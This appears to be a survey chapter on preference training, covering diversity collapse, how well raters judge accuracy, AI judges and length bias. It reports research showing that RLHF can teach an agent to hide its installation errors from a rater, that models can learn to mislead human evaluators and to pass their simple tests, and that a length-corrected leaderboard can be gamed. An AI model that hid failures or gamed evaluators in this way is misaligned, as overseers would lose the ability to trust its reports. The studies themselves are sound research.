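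*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 56% to 93% between the pretrained version of Olmo 3, an open model, and its final reasoning version. This comparison covers all of the model's later training, including worked examples and rewards for correct answers, so it doesn't show that preference training raised accuracy.

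### Variety as a test

Variety is a clearer test of crowding out than accuracy, because raters catch some errors and nobody knows how much weight accuracy ends up with in the reward. Someone who asks for a joke about coffee ten times may want ten different jokes. But a rater who compares two answers can't see that the model tells everyone else the same joke, and a reward model scores one answer at a time, so sameness across many answers can't directly affect the reward.

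In the linear-normal case, variety should not fall, because the covariance stays at Σ. More generally, answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions relative to each other. If variety falls among equally good answers, their rewards must differ for some reason other than quality.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, think that ground is typicality. Psychologists have found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer conventional text even when it is no better. To model this, they add to the true reward a bonus for answers that the reference model finds likely:

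$$r = r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}.$$

Substituting this into the formula for the optimal model gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Suppose a reference model produces three equally good coffee jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With γ = 2, the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. With γ = 5, the most common joke's share rises to 92%. For a normal distribution, the covariance shrinks from Σ to Σ/γ.

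One test for the bias used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimated effect of typicality on helpfulness ratings, α, was 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which pretrained model was used to measure typicality, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. But two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and if clearer text is also more typical, part of α reflects a real difference in quality.

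Variety could also collapse without any such bias. Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, and a small β magnifies small differences. At β = 0.02, a score gap of 0.1 between two equally good jokes multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by about 148.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how uniform models' answers are by giving 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured similarity by converting answers to vectors and comparing their directions, so that identical answers score 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced the same motto word for word.

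Those scores are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that answers to unrelated requests receive. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the data of Jiang and colleagues, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety. That is about two to three times as many, a much smaller excess than the original comparison suggested.

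When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that their paid participants had used language models to write most of their answers. Neither study compares models before and after preference training, so neither can show why the models repeat themselves.

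That comparison is possible with Olmo 3 because its developers released the model from every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much those answers varied in meaning. The figures below are scaled so that the pretrained model's variety is 100.

| Version of Olmo 3 | After fine-tuning on example answers | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
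|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, which answers directly | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Think, which reasons first | 38 | 34 | 38 |

DPO removed more than a third of the variety that the Instruct version still had. The comparisons did not directly reward or penalise variety, so this is good evidence of crowding out. DPO removed only about a tenth from the Think version, which had already lost most of its variety by learning from the reasoning of just two other models. DPO slightly increased variety on a few mathematics and programming tasks.

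As with accuracy, fine-tuning on example answers reduced variety more than preference training did. This loss isn't inevitable either. The Instruct version began as a copy of the fine-tuned Think version and regained some variety after training on broader examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also leave a model more varied than its target.

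Some of the lost variety was only variety in mistakes. To measure how much, Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone. Among these, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 38% remained on a programming test. They made this split only for training as a whole, so we can't tell how much of the variety lost to DPO was only in mistakes.

On creative writing prompts, the Think version's wording became far more varied after training, but the content of its stories became much more alike. Measuring only the variety of wording would have missed this loss. An AI judge preferred the trained model's stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. Users therefore get a better story when they ask for one, but if they ask for ten, the stories resemble each other.

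Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made at the time of use cannot restore the lost variety by themselves, but the only remedy they tested was switching off the model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's variety in their tests by asking for five answers along with the probability of each. People rated pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The pairs scored 1.83 when the model received an ordinary request, 2.93 when it had to write several jokes at once, and 3.01 when it also had to give probabilities, so the probabilities added little. They helped more with poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 under the same three kinds of request.

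Schaeffer and colleagues had more modest success with rewording the prompt. Their best prompts, one of which told the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. Still, the less common answers had not disappeared. This follows from the formula for the optimal model, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a positive number and so can make an answer very rare but never impossible.

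## How well raters can judge accuracy

Even a modest reward for accuracy can stop polish from crowding it out, but whether a real reward gives accuracy enough weight depends on what raters can see. Some raters may reward polish because it's pleasant to read, but even a perfect reasoner who cares only about accuracy will reward polish.

### Why a rational rater rewards polish

Suppose that in the writing a rater knows, polish $p$ and accuracy $a$ follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.4, because people who know a subject tend to write about it well. The rater sees polish exactly. The rater also checks the facts, but in a hurry, so the check gives $c = a + \varepsilon$, where the error ε has variance 4. The best estimate of accuracy is a weighted sum, $w_p\,p + w_c\,c$, whose error has no correlation with either clue. That requires

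$$w_p + 0.4\,w_c = 0.4, \qquad 0.4\,w_p + 5\,w_c = 1,$$

where 5 is the variance of the check. The solution is $w_p = 0.33$ and $w_c = 0.17$, so the rater relies on polish about twice as much as on the check. In familiar writing this is the right thing to do. An answer that is one unit more polished is on average 0.4 units more accurate, and the rater's estimate rises by 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.4, which is also 0.4.

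Suppose training raises polish by three units but doesn't change accuracy. The check gives the same result on average, but the rater's estimate of accuracy rises by one unit. The estimate is wrong because it relies on a correlation between polish and accuracy that training has broken. The rater would notice the error only by finding out later which answers were right.

A better check makes the rater harder to fool:

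| Error variance of the check | Weight on polish | Weight on the check | Imagined gain in accuracy when only polish rises, by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

Four raters who pooled their checks before judging could cut the error variance from 4 to 1, if their mistakes were independent. Collecting four separate votes reduces the noise in the reward, but each voter still judges from their own checks alone and so gives polish the same weight as before.

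Still, this hurried rater gives accuracy about half as much weight as polish. If the reward model can pick up both qualities, that weight prevents crowding out in the linear-normal case unless the correlation between accuracy and polish in the reference model's answers is below about −0.53. Accuracy is more likely to be neglected than crowded out.

### When part of the work is out of sight

Raters also have to guess when they can't see everything a model did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a rater who sees only an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and judges by the expected value under that belief. Write $G(s)$ for the true value of what happened, $O(s)$ for what the rater sees of it, and $B$ for the rater's belief. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF then learns to reward

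$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big].$$

Whenever $G_{\text{obs}}$ is greater than $G$, the rater overestimates the result.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide the error messages. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a working installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because the user will struggle to repair it. Leaving the computer alone is worth 0. The rater sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention the program, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent never tried to install it and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The rater therefore values that log at −1.2, which is better than the −4 for a visible error.

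| What the agent does | Average true value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Doesn't install | 0 | −1.2 |

RLHF teaches this agent to hide its errors. To prevent that, the rater would have to be at least two-thirds sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure.

When the rater is too suspicious, the agent wastes effort on reassurance, for instance by producing long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues consider the case where a given outcome always looks the same to the rater. They prove that if RLHF and the true objective then favour different behaviour, the behaviour RLHF favours has at least one of two faults compared with the truly best behaviour. Either it makes the rater overestimate the agent's performance more, or it gives up true value so that the rater underestimates that performance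 less.

A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved would not be fooled, because they would know that this agent always attempts the task and that an empty log therefore always means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They also tried building the rater's beliefs into the training. In four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF failed, this method found the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. To use the method, a developer would need to know what each rater would believe after seeing each observation.

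### What evaluators missed in 2023 and 2024

Early experiments suggested that people's checks were poor. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, researchers told models of the time, such as Llama 2 13B, to answer in different styles. Crowdworkers then looked for errors, with instructions to use Google or Wikipedia. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers, which at the median pay of just over £13 an hour meant less than three minutes per pair. The researchers checked about 60 answers in each style themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups reported factual errors in these shares of answers:

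| Style the model had to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the crowdworkers reported fewer errors but the researchers reported more, so assertiveness was a misleading clue to accuracy. Technical language was a sound clue, because those answers did contain fewer errors. The researchers' sample is too small to show exactly how errors vary with style, and cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for the small sample to explain.

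Wen and colleagues measured how often people misjudged a model's outputs before and after RLHF. For question answering, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the model's argument and a passage of about 5,000 tokens. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

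| Task, and what the reward was based on | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, but still made more mistakes. They tended to write a few simple tests, and the trained model had learned to pass tests like those. Its programs were also harder to read.

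Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious faults in this experiment's training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the question-answering task, the reward model didn't receive the passage, so it couldn't determine which answer was right. The language model received so little of each passage that it couldn't have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. Chandna and colleagues corrected both faults in the version that used general chat preferences. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text accounted for most of the difference.

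They didn't repeat the tests on people or retrain the other two versions. The original result now shows only that people who have the passage, but just three minutes to read it, can accept most of a model's wrong answers if the model has learned to sound right. It is much less certain that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. In the corrected version, accuracy improved a great deal even though the reward came from general chat preferences and not from any special measure of accuracy. That supports the view that at least some of the distortion is an engineering error.

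### Raters with sources and assistance

Checking facts takes a lot of time, even with a search engine. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Individual raters agreed with the answer key 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote matched it 80.6% of the time. Each rater checked about 25 sentences an hour. At the study's average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, getting a majority verdict on every sentence of a 20-sentence answer would take more than four hours of work.

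An AI rater that searched the web did better, with 87.7% accuracy. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people could also see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. At 91.3% accuracy, the chance of judging every sentence correctly in a 20-sentence answer would be about 16% if mistakes were independent. The answer key came from more careful human raters, so the accuracy figures leave out any mistakes that those raters also made.

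Raters made better use of the AI's evidence than of its reasoning and verdict. Seeing the reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Seeing only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. After more practice, raters' unaided accuracy over the whole set rose to 82.7%. By then, the evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning made them less accurate on those sentences.

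Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found a similar danger in explanations. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science news articles. Of these answers, 30% were wrong. Each person could consult the whole article, three relevant paragraphs, or an AI's explanation.

| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments that were correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
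|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| An AI's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it and the 30% share of wrong answers. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three groups, which shows how misleading that measure can be when most answers are right. People who saw the AI's explanation made up for the errors they missed by seldom rejecting a correct answer. The comparison puts AI explanations at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers asked the AI to justify each answer but told participants that it would check whether the answer was correct.

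Ordinary people can catch most errors in short answers in under a minute when they have the source in front of them. Lists and summaries were harder to check, and for those, people got significantly better results with the whole article than with the AI's explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people using an AI fact-checker treated the underlying evidence as the most important consideration, whether or not they had an explanation.

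### What expertise adds

Experts may know things that a search doesn't turn up, but they don't always agree about what is true. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts judged factual claims against systematic reviews of medical research. They agreed on whether the claims were accurate with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.519, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A reward based on one expert's judgment will therefore be noisy even when the expert has the evidence at hand.

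In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different amounts of experience read 70 answers from doctors and 70 from ChatGPT to questions about medicines. The beginner found factual errors in 45.7% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 32.9% and the expert in 55.7%. Yet each preferred the doctor's answer at least 97% of the time. Raters can therefore agree about which answer is better without agreeing about which statements are false. That is encouraging for preference-based fine-tuning, which only requires raters to compare answers. But two of the three also thought the doctors wrote better, so writing quality and accuracy both favored the doctors. A harder test would pair accurate answers with ones that are better written but less accurate.

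Clinicians reviewing notes of their own consultations have an unusual advantage because they were there. Human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of the technology. In simulations, editing a draft took 4.5 minutes on average. Omissions may be the hardest errors to find, since the reader has to notice something that isn't there. They are even harder to find for a rater comparing two chatbot answers, because if both leave out the same drug interaction, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

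Raters can also misjudge citations. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), most of the specialists judging answers about scholarly papers didn't check whether the citations and references were accurate. The early crowdworkers similarly preferred answers with dead web links. A citation suggests that somebody has checked the claim, but a model can create that impression without any source.

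### AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough to check every answer, and they already outperform ordinary raters on some factual tasks. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a judge with fact-checking tools agreed with the answer key on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. The fact-checking reward that Chen and colleagues built also combines search with AI judgment.

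AI judges aren't misled by the same things as the crowdworkers of 2023. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave three models pairs of answers in which the wrong one had the more persuasive style. The table shows how often each judge still chose the right answer:

| Style of the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive, against a hesitant right answer | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
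| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Fabricated citations | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Fabricated citations, after a warning | 90.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% |

The tests of assertiveness and citations drew on the same set of questions, so Claude probably knew most of the right answers even though it sometimes deferred to an invented source. Asking it to review its own judgment corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes, while warning it in advance prevented 62. In the review, it typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its judgment had been unbiased.

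Formatting matters more when it is the only difference between two answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared formatted and plain versions of the same content. On 30 pairs, four of five AI judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. Yin and colleagues tested formatting on mathematics, where a judge can check the working. The rational rater would do much the same, relying on style when the accuracy check is weak or shows no difference and mostly ignoring it when the check is good.

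Checks of accuracy are often weak on specialist questions. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and an AI judge graded answers to open-ended exam questions, and their agreement was 0.649 on Cohen's kappa. The AI relied more than the experts did on overlap with the reference answer's wording, and it often missed errors that depended on context. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that AI grades on a Polish legal exam also diverged substantially from the examiners' grades. AI judges don't always grade by the reference answer they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) deliberately swapped in a different reference, and the judges often relied on what they had learned in training instead.

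Developers usually test an AI judge by comparing it with people, so the choice of people matters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared AI judgments of research reports with those of near-experts, who were working close to their own field, and deep experts, who were working squarely within it. The AI agreed more with the near-experts. When shown the AI's reasons for disagreeing, near-experts were also more likely to adopt its answer, while deep experts more often treated the difference as a matter of opinion. A developer who tests a judge only against near-experts will therefore overestimate how well it matches deep experts.

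## Length as a rewarded quality

A rater who can't tell whether an answer is accurate can still see that it is long. Length is also easy to measure exactly, so researchers can use it to test how much of a reward gain comes from a single visible feature. Singhal and colleagues did this in 2023, and in one of their three experiments almost the whole gain came from length.

### How much of the gain was length

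The researchers trained Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the comparisons came from upvotes on technical question-and-answer sites. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, and the one it wrote under instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" was labeled worse without anyone rating it.

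The trained models wrote longer answers in all three cases. To separate the effect of length from other effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. In a hypothetical example, 90 of 100 answers are short and score 0 before training, and the other 10 are long and score 1. After training, 10 are short and score 0.1, and 90 are long and score 1.1. The average reward has risen from 0.1 to 1.0, but by only 0.1 within each band, so about 11% of the gain is unrelated to length.

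| Comparisons | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain | Gain within length bands | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

Stack's higher share may partly be an artefact. Its answers started close to the maximum allowed length, so the model had little room to gain by writing more. The 2% for WebGPT is also uncertain, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same bands. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the overlap was greater, WebGPT's share was 15%.

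Even an exact figure would not show how much the answers improved, because some improvements make an answer longer. Describing a second cause of an illness, for example, takes another sentence, which moves the answer into a longer band, so the calculation attributes the improvement to length. Before training, the WebGPT model answered that a magnet would separate paper cups from plastic cups. After training, it gave the correct answer, iron nails and aluminium nails, and added a paragraph about the other options. But the trained Stack model answered a question about detecting an unplugged power cord on Symbian, an old phone operating system, by writing at length about Android.

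### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores the content of an answer. For an answer of $\ell$ tokens and a target length of $L$, the reward is

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|.$$

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer gets a reward of 0.5 and a 156-token answer gets the maximum of 1. A panel of AI judges, built to imitate human raters, compared each trained model with the model it started from. The table shows win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

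| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| Training on length alone | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Training on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

On all three datasets, the length formula did about as well as a reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons. Training on length must have improved something besides length, because a simple preference for long answers among the judges doesn't explain the last row. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model produced more words than training on length did, but won only about half the time.

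Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty led models rewarded for length to add descriptive detail. Repetition is the easiest way to lengthen an answer, but the reference model rarely repeats itself, so the penalty discourages repetition and leaves fuller description as the easier way to write more. If so, length and detail were complements, and rewarding one increased the other. On Stack, however, the longest of eight answers did almost as well as any trained model, so the judges' preference for length could explain the whole result there.

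### What the remedies cost

Singhal and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the dependence on length. The first four in the table below change how the language model trains, and the last three change the comparisons used to fit the reward model. Each cell gives the average output length in tokens and the win rate against standard training, so a rate below 50% is a loss.

| Change | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
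|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 230, 50% | 94, 50% | 257, 50% |
| KL coefficient raised from 0.04 to 0.12 | 120, 45% | 97, 43% | 250, 45% |
| Rewards standardised by their recent mean and spread | 128, 49% | 82, 41% | 249, 46% |
| Penalty for length | failed | 72, 44% | failed |
| Overlong answers replaced during training | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Comparisons balanced by length | not reported | 82, 44% | 148, 57% |
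| Mismatched answers added to the comparisons | 139, 49% | 112, 44% | 256, 58% |
| Only comparisons the reward model found hard | 141, 44% | 97, 50% | 244, 44% |
| No preference training | 100, 42% | 59, 37% | 203, 42% |

"Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training. Tripling the KL coefficient nearly halved the length of WebGPT answers but lost more than half of the improvement in win rate. On RLCD, it didn't shorten the answers. It also didn't consistently make the reward gain less dependent on length. The share of the gain not due to length rose from 2% to 15% on WebGPT and from 53% to 57% on Stack, but fell from 27% to 19% on RLCD. In the linear-normal model, β likewise changes how far the qualities move but not their proportions.

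Balancing means discarding comparisons until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. The mismatched answers work differently. Each new pair contains an answer that a rater had rejected, now marked as the better one, and an answer to some other question. This teaches the reward model that even a poor answer to the right question beats an irrelevant one. The effects on the reward models were as follows, with accuracy on new comparisons first and then the correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt:

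| Comparisons used | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 80.0%, 0.67 | 70.0%, 0.55 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 73.1%, 0.62 | 61.9%, −0.09 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 80.0%, 0.43 | 72.6%, 0.37 |
| Only the hard ones | 58.8%, 0.67 | 77.2%, 0.57 | 59.5%, 0.31 |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT but left a reward model only slightly more accurate than chance. Having less data may explain some of that loss. On Stack, the balanced reward model was also less accurate than the original, but training with it produced a better language model, whose answers were shorter than before training and beat those from standard training 57% of the time. The accuracy test probably understated the balanced model's quality, because the longer answer is preferred in 59.6% of the Stack comparisons, and a reward model that stops favouring length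 loses an easy source of correct predictions.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong bias

The training comparisons favoured length only slightly, with the longer answer winning 55.7% of the time in WebGPT and 63.1% in RLCD. To find out why the reward models favoured length much more strongly, Singhal and colleagues tracked the models' confidence about each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, confidence stayed near zero, so the models had learned almost nothing about which answer was better. When they were confident, they usually favoured the longer answer, including when they were wrong. If a reward model learns little else, even a small effect of length can account for most of the variation in its scores.

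Optimisation then enlarges the effect. Suppose a reward model correctly learns that the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 55.7% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a score gap of ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. With β = 0.04, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.23/0.04}$, which is about 300. Real training runs stop well short of this, but the calculation shows that even a weak preference for length among raters can produce large increases in length.

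Most of the bias in these experiments therefore arose after the rating, which somewhat supports the view that it is an engineering error. But a better reward model may need better comparisons, since a larger model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate. Using DPO, which has no separate reward model, didn't help much either. It also lengthened the answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack.

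Training on preferences does not always favour length. When Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to judgements of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and training with it didn't make answers longer. A refusal, for example, is short and usually harmless. The outputs did eventually "look strange", so this reward also allowed shortcuts.

### Removing length from the rankings

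If judges favour long answers, a model can climb a leaderboard by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated how a model would score if its answers were as long as those of the baseline model it competes with. AlpacaEval consists of 805 requests, and its AI judge estimates the probability that the model's answer to each one beats the baseline's. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

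$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(a + b\,\tanh\frac{\ell - \ell_0}{s} + c\,d_x\right), \qquad \text{logistic}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $a$ is the model's advantage over the baseline, $\ell - \ell_0$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of request $x$. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in length matters less. The corrected score is the average, over all the requests, of the predictions made without the length term.

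If difficulty is ignored, a model with $a = -0.4$ and $b = 0.9$ that always writes one standard deviation more than the baseline has a predicted win rate of logistic(−0.4 + 0.9 × 0.76), or 57%. Removing the length term lowers the predicted rate to 40%, which puts the model behind the baseline instead of ahead of it.

The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo, compared against its own answers to an ordinary prompt, scored 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. After the correction, these scores were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers may still have scored lower because of leftover bias, or because they omitted something useful. On the leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, while two open models trained on preferences each fell eight.

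The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could explain a difference of that size (p = 0.07). The closer agreement suggests that the AI judge had been favouring length more than people do. It doesn't show that the corrected score is free of length bias, because Arena users like long answers too.

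The correction can be gamed. Someone could cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters except where they were good and about as long as the baseline's. The formula would then attribute the losses to length and discount them. This trick raised a score from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a safeguard that Dubois and colleagues added reduced it only to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that even without manipulation, the estimate is reliable only if a model writes both short and long answers. If every answer is long, the formula has to extrapolate to the baseline's length without data on how the model performs there.

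Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. LMSYS, the group behind the site, already used the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate each model's strength from users' votes. They added terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The length term is based on

$$\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B},$$

so that 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500. The fitted coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of users' apparent liking for lists was a liking for the longer answers that contained them.

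| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Several models shared sixth place, so a small change in score could move one of them many places. LMSYS also warns that the votes are observational. Working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better, in which case the correction removes some real merit along with the bias. Arena, as the site is now called, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues at the site, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

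Users still favoured longer answers when the models were much stronger. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers votes that people cast during their own conversations with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

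These votes don't show how much of the advantage length itself caused, because models that write more may also write better. In the same data, users also preferred answers that took longer to load, although waiting doesn't improve an answer. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that some other difference between the models could explain the result. Users may likewise take length as a sign of careful thought, or they may prefer longer answers because of some other difference between the models.

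### Reward models since 2025

Newer reward models still give longer answers higher scores, but the size of the effect depends on how one measures it. Li, Cheng and colleagues tested a standard reward model on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, and found a correlation of 0.53 between score and length. In the model's training data, the preferred answers averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, counting the prompt, so the correlation didn't simply come from an average preference for longer answers in that data.

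*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models. On a similar test, RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and score was 0.61 for an older model, from 2023, and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the test's leaderboard. These figures, like the 0.53, pool answers to different prompts. If essay requests get long answers with high scores and trick questions get short answers with low scores, pooling them produces a correlation even if the reward model ignores length when comparing answers to the same prompt.

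Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation between length and reward within prompts matters more. Its absolute value averaged 0.10 across the five reward models on AlpacaEval requests, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 for Singhal and colleagues' three original reward models. That is a large improvement, even though the prompts were different.

Some reward models are now biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and wrote a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer of about 477 words, nearly three times as long. The 2023 reward model was no better than chance at picking the short correct answer over the wrong one, but often picked the long correct one. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was long, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over it. Their developers had selected the training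 data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

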